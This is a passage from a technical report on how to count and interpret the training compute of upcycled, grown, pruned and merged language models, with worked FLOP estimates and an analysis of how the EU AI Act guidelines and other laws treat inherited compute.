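A figure of 120% often appears in papers on upcycling, sometimes as a measure of what the method saves. Liew and colleagues explain it with a dense parent trained on 2 trillion tokens and an upcycled successor trained on 0.4 trillion more. On their reading, a mixture of experts trained from scratch would need 2.4 trillion tokens to match the successor, so upcycling saves 2 trillion. The claimed saving is larger in compute, because training a mixture of experts on 2 trillion tokens would take 1.75 times as much compute as training the parent.

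The figure comes from Komatsuzaki and colleagues, but they were measuring how long a mixture of experts trained from scratch takes to catch up with an upcycled one. They upcycled T5 Base, a small Google language model, and compared the two models at equal amounts of additional training time. The upcycled model performed better until that time reached about 120% of the time spent training its dense parent, when the model trained from scratch caught up.

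The 120% is therefore the length of the head start. At that point, the upcycled model and the one trained from scratch have used the same additional training time, and upcycling no longer saves anything. It did save time on shorter runs, but the 120% doesn't measure how much. Komatsuzaki and colleagues recommended upcycling for budgets below 100% of the parent's and suggested that training from scratch might be preferable above that. Most of their gains came from much smaller budgets. With 46% to 55% additional training, their upcycled language models beat their dense parents by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

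#### Break-even points in larger studies

Other studies put the break-even elsewhere. *OLMoE* describes upcycling OLMo-1B, an open dense model with about 1 billion parameters, after 2 trillion tokens of training. The upcycled model had eight experts, two of them active, and trained on another 610 billion tokens. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the model trained from scratch caught up with it after roughly 500 billion tokens, only a quarter as many as the parent had trained on, and began to pull ahead near 600 billion.

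With a parent of 1 billion parameters and the multiple of 1.75, training the parent took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and training the successor on 500 billion tokens took about 5.3 × 10^21 more, for a cumulative total of 1.7 × 10^22. A model trained from scratch needed only 5.3 × 10^21 FLOP to match the successor. The cumulative total was more than three times that amount, so using it to predict the successor's performance would have given too high an estimate.

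Part of that gap reflects the upcycled model's older design rather than wasted training. An upcycled model inherits its parent's design choices, including some the developers would no longer make, whereas a fresh model can use the latest recipe. *Supercharging Olmo-core* gives this dependence on the source architecture as one reason against upcycling for a long run, but says upcycling can suit a short run if a compatible dense checkpoint already exists.

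The developers of Skywork-MoE, another large mixture-of-experts model, were more optimistic. They recommended upcycling whenever the budget for the new training is less than twice the dense parent's, according to Liew and colleagues. This threshold is a rule of thumb rather than a measured break-even point.

Liew and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in model size and in how long the parents had trained. They calculated a break-even for the special case where the parent and the successor train on the same number of tokens:

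D* ≈ 4·(N1/10^9)^(−0.7 + 0.04·log(N1/10^9)) billion tokens

N1 is the size of the dense parent. For a parent with 1 billion parameters, D* is 4 billion tokens. For one with 7 billion, the formula gives about 1.2 billion tokens. If both stages are longer than D*, a mixture of experts trained from scratch for as many tokens as the second stage alone will do better than the upcycled one. Commercial developers train on far more data than this, although training the parent for much longer than its successor raises the break-even point.

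For the upcycled model in the 7-billion-parameter example, the same fitted laws give a from-scratch equivalent of about 0.97 trillion tokens of mixture-of-experts training, or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is almost the same as the compute of its last run, which would mean that training the parent on 3 trillion tokens had almost no lasting benefit. The estimate is very uncertain, because rounding in the published coefficients allows anything from 0.4 to 2.5 trillion tokens, and the largest parent in the experiments had only 1 billion parameters and trained on about 74 billion tokens. Even the top of the range, 1.95 × 10^23 FLOP, is slightly below the cumulative figure.

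### Comparing models at equal total compute

The comparisons so far ignore the compute used to train the parent. A more useful test of cumulative compute is to give a grown model and a fresh one the same total compute, counting the parent's training in the grown model's total. If they perform equally well, cumulative compute is the right measure of the grown model.

Liew and colleagues made this comparison by using their fitted laws to find the best split of a fixed compute budget between a dense parent and its upcycled successor. They found that using the whole budget to train one model from scratch always gave a lower loss. This implies that cumulative compute overstates an upcycled model's from-scratch equivalent even when the developer plans both stages well. A developer who already has a suitable parent faces a different choice, because the earlier compute has already been used.

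Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, got a more favourable result by growing models that were already mixtures of experts. They report that the grown model matched or slightly outperformed a large model trained from scratch with the same total compute. They also found that the more compute the parent had received, the better the successor was.

The way the layers were added may explain part of the difference. Stacking repeats the whole sequence of layers, so the last layer of the first copy feeds into the first layer of the second. Wang and colleagues instead placed each copied layer next to its original. In a well-trained model, the typical size of the weights rises gradually from layer to layer through most of the network. Stacking interrupts this pattern with a drop about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers, and repairing it takes training compute.

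In one experiment, doubling the layers of a mixture of experts with 3 billion parameters, 700 million of them active, gave a lower loss and better test scores when the layers were repeated in place than when they were stacked. The advantage appeared once the parent had trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter, which many developers treat as the best balance between model size and data. Liew and Kato mostly stacked models that had trained past that point, so their early break-even may partly reflect a weakness of stacking rather than of growth in general.

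Wang and colleagues also enlarged models by doubling both the number of experts and the number active for each token. They could reuse a trained router, whereas upcycling must start with a random one. Adding small random changes to the copied experts' weights, about 1% of the weights' normal spread, raised average test accuracy by roughly 1%. This differs from the earlier findings on upcycling, perhaps because the trained router already distinguished between the experts.

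In the largest experiment, a model grew from 17 billion to 70 billion parameters, using a dataset of 1 trillion tokens. Its average accuracy was 10.6% higher than that of a fresh model given the same additional compute, so the parent's training did help at that scale. The comparison doesn't establish whether the gain justified all the compute spent on the parent, because the fresh model had a smaller total budget.

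The evidence therefore doesn't support a single discount for the parent of an enlarged model. Dense models turned into mixtures of experts seem to lose much of the parent's value over a long second stage of training. Mixtures of experts that grow into larger ones seem to keep more of it, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one research group's tests of its own method.

An outsider may not know that a model grew. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes growing a mixture of experts to 120 billion parameters, notes that reports on frontier models mention growth only in passing and leave out the method. An outsider can't apply 6ND correctly without knowing the model's size at each stage.

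### Cutting a model down

Pruning usually takes far less compute than growth, because most of what the successor needs is already in the parent. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes a large example of pruning, in which Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B, released in 2025, from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. Nvidia removed over a third of the parameters so that the model would run faster on a single server with eight chips.

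Nvidia first built a library of replacements for the parts of each layer in the parent model that take less compute to run. Some had no attention, and others had a narrower feed-forward part, down to 10% of the original width. It trained each replacement separately to imitate the original part. An optimisation program then chose one version of every layer to maximise quality within limits on speed and memory. Removing attention left runs of consecutive feed-forward layers, which Nvidia merged into fewer, wider layers that chips can process in parallel.

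The assembled model needed further training because its parts had been trained separately. Nvidia trained it on 65 billion tokens by distillation and then on 88 billion more in continued pretraining. By the 6ND formula, this retraining took 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues use the same formula to estimate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the parent, so the retraining used about 0.6% as much compute as the parent's training.

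The model then went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, many of them written by DeepSeek-R1, and reinforcement learning, in which it tried problems and received rewards for good answers. The main reinforcement learning run took about 140,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations per second, as Liew and colleagues assume for their own H100 training, the run used 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because the model spent most of the time generating answers, which usually uses the chips less efficiently than training does.

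| Stage | Amount of training | Compute (FLOP) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Whole parent model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 98.9% |
| Distillation | 65 billion tokens | 9.9 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
| Continued pretraining | 88 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 140,000 chip-hours | About 2.0 × 10^23 | 0.5% |
| Whole lineage | | 3.84 × 10^25 | 100% |

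The table leaves out the training of the replacement parts, the fine-tuning on a dataset of about 33 million examples, some shorter reinforcement learning runs and the compute behind the teacher models. Nvidia's own training therefore probably came to somewhat more than 1% of the parent's compute, though only about half the compute in the table went into repairing the pruned model.

Last-run compute is almost useless for predicting what this model can do. A 253-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP would see 153 billion tokens, or 0.6 tokens per parameter, about a thirtieth of the usual 20, and would perform very poorly. The pruned model, tested before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 88.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against its parent's 88.6. It beat the parent by 80.4 to 69.6 on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and by 83.2 to 73.7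 on RULER, which tests the handling of long documents. The choice of data for continued pretraining probably explains much of these gains, but the near-tie on general knowledge is hard to explain without the parent's training.

Cumulative compute is much more accurate here, but it doesn't account for how much of the parent the developer removed. If Nvidia had cut the model to 10 billion parameters and retrained it briefly, the cumulative figure would still have been about 3.8 × 10^25. The small model could not have kept all the abilities of a model forty times its size, because size limits performance separately from data, as the term B·N^(−β) in the scaling formula reflects. For a pruned model, cumulative compute is better read as a rough ceiling on the from-scratch equivalent. A forecaster also needs the final size and some test scores to judge how far below that ceiling the model lies.

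A large inherited total can mislead in comparisons between model generations. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a later Nvidia model, a mixture of experts with 55 billion active parameters, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. Its pretraining used 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the pruned 2025 model's cumulative compute, yet Nvidia calls the newer model its most capable so far. Data and training methods improved between the two releases, and almost all of the older model's total is compute that Meta had spent on Llama 3.1 with an older recipe.

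## How should the compute behind a merged model be added up?

Adding up the declared totals of a merged model's parents counts their shared training more than once, so a developer has to add up the individual training runs, counting each one once.

### Averages and task vectors

Weight averaging, the simplest way to merge, requires parents with the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the others. Task arithmetic, a method from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), works with changes to the weights. Subtracting the weights of a base model, θ0, from those of a fine-tuned successor, θi, gives a "task vector" containing everything the fine-tuning changed. The developer scales these vectors and adds them to the base:

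θ = θ0 + Σ λi(θi − θ0)

The coefficient λi controls how far the merged model moves towards parent i. With a single parent, a coefficient of 0 gives the base, 1 gives the parent and 0.5 gives the point halfway between. When the coefficients add up to 1, the base θ0 cancels out of the formula and leaves a weighted average of the parents, although the base's training is still present in every parent.

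*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) describes two popular refinements that edit the task vectors before merging. TIES-Merging drops the smallest changes and, where parents moved a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest.

Taking a weighted average of two models with 671 billion parameters each requires two multiplications and one addition per weight, or about 2 × 10^12 FLOP. Training one such model on nine tokens takes about the same amount of compute if it has 37 billion active parameters.

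### Why the parents usually share an ancestor

Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a network that performs much worse than either. The neurons in a layer have no fixed order, so two networks can learn similar features but store them in different positions. Averaging position by position then mixes unrelated features.

Yadav and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks that had shared part of their training could be averaged without losing accuracy, but accuracy could collapse if they had trained entirely separately. Some researchers have tried reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging, so a shared ancestor may not be necessary.

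In practice, though, merging generally relies on a common base, and the shared training that makes it work also makes the parents' histories overlap.

### Counting each run once

Let R(A) be the set of training runs on any path leading to model A in the lineage graph. The cumulative compute of A, written C(A), is the sum of the compute of those runs. Merging A with B adds no training run, so the merged model's history is the union of R(A) and R(B). A run that belongs to both sets appears only once in the union, because the developer carried it out only once. That gives:

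C(merged) = C(A) + C(B) − C(shared runs)

Suppose a base model took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. One team trains a branch from it with 1 × 10^23 FLOP, and another trains a second branch with 2 × 10^23. Adding the two parents' cumulative totals, 3.4 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^24, gives 6.9 × 10^24, which counts the base twice. Subtracting the base once gives the correct total of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

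Adding the parents' totals counts their shared base model once per parent, so the error grows with the number of parents. If three teams each use 1 × 10^23 FLOP to train a branch from a base model that took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the parents' totals add up to 1.02 × 10^25. This exceeds the AI Act's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk, but the correct total is only 3.6 × 10^24.

With several parents, subtracting the overlaps is awkward because some parents may share a run that others don't. It is easier to list each run once and add up the compute, but this requires records of individual runs, not just totals. The list should split a run at each checkpoint where a branch starts. If one branch starts at 9 trillion tokens and another at the end of the same run, at 10 trillion, the merged model's total includes 10 trillion tokens of that run, not 19 trillion.

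### Averaging checkpoints of one run

Developers often average several checkpoints from a single training run. Each checkpoint's history includes all the training of the earlier ones, so the merged model's training compute is that of the run up to the last checkpoint. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a released base model that averages the last six checkpoints of pretraining, saved about 1.6 billion tokens apart. Adding up the compute behind all six checkpoints separately would make the declared figure almost six times as large.

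*Model Merging* (2026), a thesis, treats checkpoint averaging as a special case of merging. But for counting compute, checkpoint averaging belongs with ordinary training.

Averaging checkpoints can improve a model substantially. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested it at ByteDance on dense models of up to 70 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models of up to 200 billion. While the learning rate was still constant, averaging raised the HumanEval programming score from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 1.3 billion active parameters, and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 10 billion.

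They explain the improvement by treating the loss near its minimum as a bowl:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½δᵀHδ

Here θ* is the lowest point of the bowl, δ is a checkpoint's displacement from it and H describes how steeply the sides curve. At a constant learning rate, training keeps moving the weights around the sides. Averaging checkpoints partly cancels their displacements, so the average is nearer the bottom. A cooldown also moves the weights towards the bottom, so averaging helps less afterwards.

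Li and colleagues tested whether averaging could replace the cooldown. They trained the smaller model from 1.4 trillion tokens for another 250 billion, once at a constant learning rate and once with a cooldown. The averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate run were better than the cooled-down model early on and about as good later. A forecaster should therefore compare an averaged model with cooled-down models trained with the same compute, because comparing it with raw checkpoints would make the averaging look like extra training.

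Averaging checkpoints may save compute when a developer wants to estimate midway through a run how good the finished model will be. The 250-billion-token cooldown took about 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP, or 18% of the compute used on the 1.4 trillion tokens before it, and averaging gives a similar estimate without a cooldown. But averaging doesn't seem to give a lasting advantage in further training. When Li and colleagues continued pretraining from an averaged checkpoint, the loss started slightly lower than from an ordinary one but ended at about the same level.

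*Extra-Merge* (2026) uses a plain average of recent checkpoints as the standard baseline for new methods. Many declared models may therefore include this averaging step, but it doesn't affect how their compute should be counted.

### Training branches in order to combine them

In other projects, developers train separate branches to combine them later. For *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-2 7B, a dense 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They trained one copy on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, another on 210 billion tokens of code and a third on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia text.

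They then built a mixture of experts. The feed-forward layers of the three specialists and the original model became the four experts, and they averaged the remaining weights across the four models. The new router needed training, so they trained the whole model on another 80 billion tokens, with two experts active for each token.

Training the three branches took 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND formula. Using two experts raises the active parameters to 11 or 12 billion, so the joint stage took another 5 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. If S is the compute used to train Llama-2 7B, cumulative compute is S plus roughly 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Adding up the four parents' totals would count S four times, because the fourth parent is Llama-2 7B itself and the other three were trained from it.

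The branches improved at some tasks but became much worse at others. The code specialist's HumanEval score rose from 12.8 to 31.7, while its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 58.5 to 29.9. Sukhbaatar and colleagues report that the combined model narrowed the gap with the specialists in code and mathematics while keeping abilities that the specialists had lost. They also trained a single dense model on the same data, which raised its average score across all their tests from 40.7 to 44.5. Some of the combined model's improvement over Llama-2 7B therefore comes from the additional data and doesn't depend on using branches.

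*Command A* (2025) describes a commercial model that the Canadian AI company Cohere built with two rounds of merging. Cohere pretrained a model with 111 billion parameters and fine-tuned it to follow instructions. It then trained six specialists from that model, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents and answering from retrieved text. It merged these, trained six more specialists from the result using reinforcement learning and preference data, and merged again. Final training improved the model's style and repaired faults that merging had introduced.

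The correct total counts the pretraining run, the instruction-tuning run, each of the twelve specialist runs and the final stage once. Adding the parents' totals at each merge would count pretraining six times after the first round and 36 times after the second.

Cohere used weighted averages throughout because it found no significant benefit from more complex methods. A weighted average of weighted averages is also a weighted average, so a developer could write a two-stage merge as a single formula, but this would not remove any of the training runs in between. Cohere also sometimes merged a specialist with the model it came from, to recover abilities lost in specialisation. This adds no compute to the total, because the specialist's compute already includes that of the earlier model.

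### The Chimera models

The German company TNG Technology Consulting merged finished models from another developer, DeepSeek. Its first Chimera, R1T, came out in April 2025 and has two parents, according to the company's *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* model card. They are the reasoning model R1 and V3-0324, a March 2025 update of V3 that gives shorter answers. Both parents descend from DeepSeek-V3, and all of these models have 671 billion parameters.

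*Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) describes how TNG built the merged model without further training. TNG took R1's routed experts, which the router chooses among for each token, and took everything else from V3-0324, including the attention layers, the routers and the shared experts that process every token. The merged model performed about as well as R1 on a combined score from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while producing 40% fewer tokens.

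The second Chimera, R1T2, followed in July 2025. TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) names three parents: V3-0324, R1 and R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1. A copy of the model card, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera* page, gives these scores:

| Test | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | R1T | R1T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
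| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 49.6 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 44.9 | 52.0 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 64.4 |

TNG took most of the parents' scores from published results instead of running the tests itself, so small differences mean little. On this broader set of tests, R1T looks weaker against R1 than it did in the original paper. R1T2 matches or beats R1 on all four tests but scores below R1-0528 on each. TNG says R1T2 is more than twice as fast as R1-0528, largely because it writes shorter answers.

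The two ways of counting give very different totals for R1T2. Counting V3's pretraining once for each of R1T2's three parents gives 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP before any post-training. Adding R1's later training, which one estimate puts at about 20% of its compute budget, would take the total past 10^25 FLOP. Counting each run once gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, plus whatever DeepSeek used for the two updates. If DeepSeek built R1-0528 from R1's weights, R1's later training is also shared and counts only once.

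Even when added up correctly, cumulative compute predicts R1T2's abilities poorly. R1T2 scores lower than R1-0528, although its cumulative compute must be at least as high because it includes all of R1-0528's training runs and some others. A merged model can fall between its parents in ability even though its cumulative compute is at least as high as each parent's.

### Whether branch compute is fully additive

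A historical total by definition includes the compute of every branch, because the developer performed those operations. Using the same sum to predict the merged model's quality assumes that merging produces a model as good as one trained on all the branches' data with the same total compute. Training nine specialists does take about as much compute as training one model of the same size on all nine datasets, since the 6ND estimate depends only on model size (N) and the total number of tokens (D).

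Yadav and colleagues compared merged models with specialist models and jointly trained models. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM-2 at four sizes from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters, starting from both the pretrained version and an instruction-tuned one. Each specialist learned one of eight kinds of task, such as summarisation or question answering. They then ran 384 experiments, merging two to eight specialists at a time, and measured performance on those tasks and on four kinds that no specialist had trained on.

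The merged models usually did worse than the specialists on the specialists' own tasks. For 8-billion-parameter models built from the pretrained version, merging two models gave 66% of the specialists' performance, and merging eight gave only 39%. For those built from the instruction-tuned version, the figure fell from 91% to 86%. Larger models generally lost less. A stronger common ancestor therefore provided a better starting point and also preserved more of the branches' training in the merge.

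Merging did better on new kinds of task, where merged models usually beat their base model. When Yadav and colleagues merged more than six instruction-tuned specialists with at least 24 billion parameters, the result also beat a model trained jointly on all eight kinds of task. So branch compute can be worth more than joint training on this measure and less than separate training on another.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked at how the benefit changes as the number of branches grows. They trained nine specialists in mathematics, science and code from each of several Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Across 10,866 merged models, the average loss followed this formula:

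L = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

N is the model's size and k is the number of specialists merged. L∞(N) is a floor that the loss approaches as k grows, and A(N) and b are fitted. The second term shrinks because averaging more specialists reduces the random variation between their task vectors. In the theory behind the formula, the floor depends on the base model and the average task vector, so adding more specialists of the same sort doesn't lower it.

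Merging five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement from merging all nine, and merging six gave about 90%. The last three therefore used a third of the branch compute, on average, for about a tenth of the gain. On benchmark tests with Llama models, scores levelled off sooner, at around three specialists. The choice of merging method mattered little for large models, as Yadav and colleagues had also found.

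According to Wang and colleagues, merging came close to the performance of a single model fine-tuned on all the domains while using negligible GPU time. That GPU time can cover only the merging step, because each specialist model needed its own training run. A developer who downloads existing specialists saves the training compute, but whoever trained them still used it.

These results don't support giving branch compute full credit in a forecast, but they don't establish a single discount to apply instead. For example, Cohere notes that merging runs that differ only in their random seeds can reduce overfitting. Each run adds to cumulative compute, but two runs that learn the same material separately are unlikely to be as useful as one run of twice the length.

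When the branches are small, the discount makes little difference. In the worked example, the total is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the branches get no credit and 3.6 × 10^24 if they get full credit. Under the 2020 scaling law, that 9% gap changes the predicted loss by about 0.4%, while counting the base twice changes it by about 3%. Checking that the base isn't counted twice is therefore a forecaster's first priority. The discount matters only when branches make up a large part of the total, as they may when they involve hundreds of billions of tokens.

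### A parent mixed in at 5%

Under the count-once rule, a parent with a coefficient of 0.05 adds as much compute as one with a coefficient of 0.5. That seems too much, because the merged model keeps only a little of what a parent with a small coefficient learned. If the loss on a specialist's own task is quadratic, with its minimum at the specialist's weights, moving a fraction λ of the way from the base to the specialist closes 1 − (1 − λ)² of the loss gap between them. A coefficient of 0.05 would then capture about 10% of the improvement.

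Some traits don't carry over in proportion to a parent model's share of the merge, though. Klagges and colleagues varied R1's share in merges with V3-0324 and found that general reasoning ability improved fairly smoothly as that share rose. But the merged models generally didn't produce the marker that R1 uses to close its reasoning until R1's share reached about 50.4%, after which they usually did. At a 5% share, the marker would probably be absent.

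A parent's share is also unclear when a merge takes whole components. DeepSeek's router picks 8 of 256 routed experts in each layer, so in a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, the routed experts hold about 654 billion. R1 supplied these experts to R1T, which makes up about 97% of R1T's stored weights, and V3-0324 supplied less than 3%. Yet V3-0324 supplied about 45% of the weights active for any given token, and R1T's answers were much shorter than R1's.

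Counting the small parent in full is safer for a declaration. If the rule scaled compute by the merge coefficient, developers could lower their declared figure by choosing a different formula. If it ignored parents below a minimum share, developers would have a reason to keep a parent's share just under that minimum. Counting in full usually adds little to the total because the parents share most of their training history. In the worked example, the smaller branch raises the total by about 3%, whatever its coefficient. A forecaster who knows the coefficient can still discount the branch.

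### Discarded branches and the search for merge weights

If a developer trains a branch but leaves it out of the merge, cumulative compute excludes it, because none of its weights reach the successor and so it isn't an ancestor. The same applies to part of a run. Li and colleagues deliberately trained a small model at a very high learning rate until its training collapsed, then averaged three checkpoints from before the collapse and resumed training from the average. The original run's training after the last of those checkpoints contributed no weights to the final model.

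Discarded branches can still influence the result by helping developers choose better ones. Cohere, for example, tried merges that left out one specialist at a time to find which ones were harming the others, and put much of its effort into changing how the specialists were trained. Casper and colleagues propose counting all compute used on a project, which would include these abandoned versions. A developer can report this project compute separately, because the lineage total should cover only the compute that produced the weights the successor inherited, not experiments that only informed the developer's decisions.

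The search for merge weights is harder to classify. Cohere adjusted the coefficients by hand and by trying small changes around the best candidate so far, guided by about 500 evaluation metrics. Each merge took little compute, but testing it took a substantial amount. The tests run by Wang and colleagues, who scored their models on 30 million tokens in each of nine domains, allow a rough estimate. At 2N operations per token, testing one merged 72-billion-parameter model this way would take about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP. Testing 1,000 candidates would take 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP, more than a third of the compute for the smaller branch in the worked example.

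The developer uses the results of those tests to set the final weights, which resembles training but with a few adjustable numbers instead of billions. Because the tests are not training runs and have no edge in a lineage graph, their compute is best declared as a separate item. It matters most when the branches were small. Some methods instead learn the coefficients by running backward passes through the model. This is ordinary training, so its compute belongs in the cumulative total.

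## Which ancestors do current laws and proposed standards count?

The European Commission interprets the European Union's AI Act as counting the compute behind any weights a model inherits, whoever trained them, toward that model's training compute. California and New York also count an earlier model's original training run, but their duties appear to apply only to a company that has itself used enough compute to pass the threshold. None of these laws currently counts the compute used to train a distillation teacher, although Casper and colleagues argue that developers should count it.

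### What the EU total includes

The AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that this amount covers activities intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but it doesn't mention earlier models.

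The Commission filled this gap in its July 2025 guidelines. As a general rule, it expects providers, the companies that place models on the EU market under their own names, to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a provider builds a model from existing weights, whether by continued pretraining, upcycling, pruning, merging or averaging, the compute used to train those weights counts. The rule makes no exception for weights that another company trained or released openly.

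The guidelines don't specify how to treat training that several parents share. The natural reading of "cumulative" is that each run counts once.

The European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update, dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The 2026 dates are probably mistakes rather than signs of a revision, because the Commission's page lists no later version and the update describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion.

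The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must give the Commission a compute estimate to two significant figures and describe its method. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, but leaving out a parent model usually causes a much larger error. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, declaring only the last run would understate the total by 83%.

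When a large inherited compute total leads to a presumption about a model's classification, the provider can contest it. A provider might do so if a merged or pruned model performs far worse than its cumulative compute suggests. The provider must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts based on scaling laws, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

For models below the systemic-risk level, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributed to parameter updates. Generating synthetic data therefore counts towards the 10^25 threshold but not towards the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. The rule on inherited weights refers specifically to cumulative compute, so it is not entirely clear how it applies at the lower threshold.

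### Synthetic data and distillation

The Commission doesn't require providers to count the compute used to train a model that they use as a distillation teacher. But if the data the teacher generates isn't publicly accessible, they must count the forward passes that generated it, including those for data they later discarded. A provider that generates 100 such samples and trains on the best ten therefore counts the compute for all 100.

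Suppose a developer trains a new 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model with 37 billion active parameters. Training the new model takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text takes roughly 2 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, if the developer keeps all of the text. The declared total is then 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the teacher's pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as DeepSeek-V3's did, including that pretraining would make the total more than 25 times as large.

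If the same trillion tokens were publicly accessible, the developer could leave out the generation compute too and declare only 6 × 10^22. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. This reason makes sense for text collected from the web, but not for data the developer generated itself, because the developer knows where that data came from. The exclusion has no exception for this case, so a developer could lower its declared total by publishing its synthetic data.

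The rules are less clear when one model supplies both weights and outputs. Nvidia took most of the weights of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B from Llama 3.1 405B and trained replacement parts to imitate the original ones. The Llama model's training compute counts because the model supplied weights, but it would be exempt if Nvidia had used the model only as a teacher. Counting it is the better reading, because otherwise any developer could remove a parent model's compute from its total by briefly distilling from that parent.

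The guidelines also exclude the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and compute used purely for evaluation. Failed experiments don't count if their only benefit was what the developers learned from them. With these exclusions, the European total is fairly close to cumulative compute as defined by lineage. The main addition is the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which influences what the model learns but doesn't train any of the weights.

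### A developer's later work on its own model

The Commission treats a provider's successive versions of a model as one model. The model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the provider later does to it, before or after release. As the law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), such work never creates a new model. The same applies if another company does the work on the provider's behalf.

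A developer therefore can't restart the count by giving a new version a different name. On this approach, DeepSeek's V3, V3.1 and V3.2 would be one model, with about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP of combined pretraining. Ignoring post-training, DeepSeek could add about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP more before reaching the systemic-risk threshold. Providers must keep monitoring their compute use after release because later training may take a model over the threshold.

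Where the lifecycle ends is less obvious when the second stage is very large. For example, a developer might upcycle a dense model and then train the result for longer than the original was trained. The guidelines' broad wording suggests that the result is still the same model, although it has a different architecture and far more parameters. Whether it is the same model affects the provider's documentation more than the compute figure, because the parent's compute counts either way under the rule on inherited weights.

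### When another company modifies the model

The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third as much training compute as the original model.

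If the active parameter count stays the same, N cancels out of the 6ND formula and only the token counts need to be compared. A company that continues training another developer's 10-billion-parameter model, originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, would pass the one-third threshold after about 3.3 trillion more. In the running example, the company trains on 2 trillion, so its modification uses 20% as much compute as the original training and it doesn't become a provider.

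The Commission chose a relative threshold because modifying a large model with a given amount of data takes more compute than modifying a small one. A fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models but exclude major changes to small ones. Under the relative threshold, a modifier who enlarges the model reaches the limit with fewer tokens. In the earlier upcycling example, the parent had 7 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens, and its successor had 13 billion active parameters. A modifier would pass the one-third threshold after training the upcycled model on about 540 billion tokens, compared with 1 trillion if it had kept the original size.

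#### When the original figure is unknown

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model used, the Commission provides a fallback threshold. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise.

The fallback can change whether a modifier counts as a provider. The 2-trillion-token modification uses 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below a third of the original model's 6 × 10^23 but above the fallback of 3.3 × 10^22, so the modifier would become a provider if it didn't know the original figure. The fallback is usually stricter than the ordinary rule, because a model that has crossed a threshold must have used more compute than the threshold amount. A modifier therefore has good reason to ask for the original figure or to estimate it from the model's size and training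 data.

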